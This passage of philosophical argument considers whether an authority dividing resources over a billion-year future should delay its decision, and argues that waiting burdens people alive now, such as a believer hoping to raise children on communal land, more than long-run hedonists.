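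The authority could grant part of the share now and decide about the rest later. The hedonists would object that every year of delay loses them a year of pleasure, but by their own reckoning this is a small loss, provided that the resources will still be there. If people can use the resources for a billion years, even 10,000 years of debate takes up only 0.001 per cent of the time. People alive now would lose most from the delay, because they may die before the debate is over. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible in the whole future has little reason to mind this, but a believer who hoped to raise her children on the community's own land has a strong reason to mind. So a policy of waiting doesn't treat the petitioners alike, even though it sets the same decision date for all of them.
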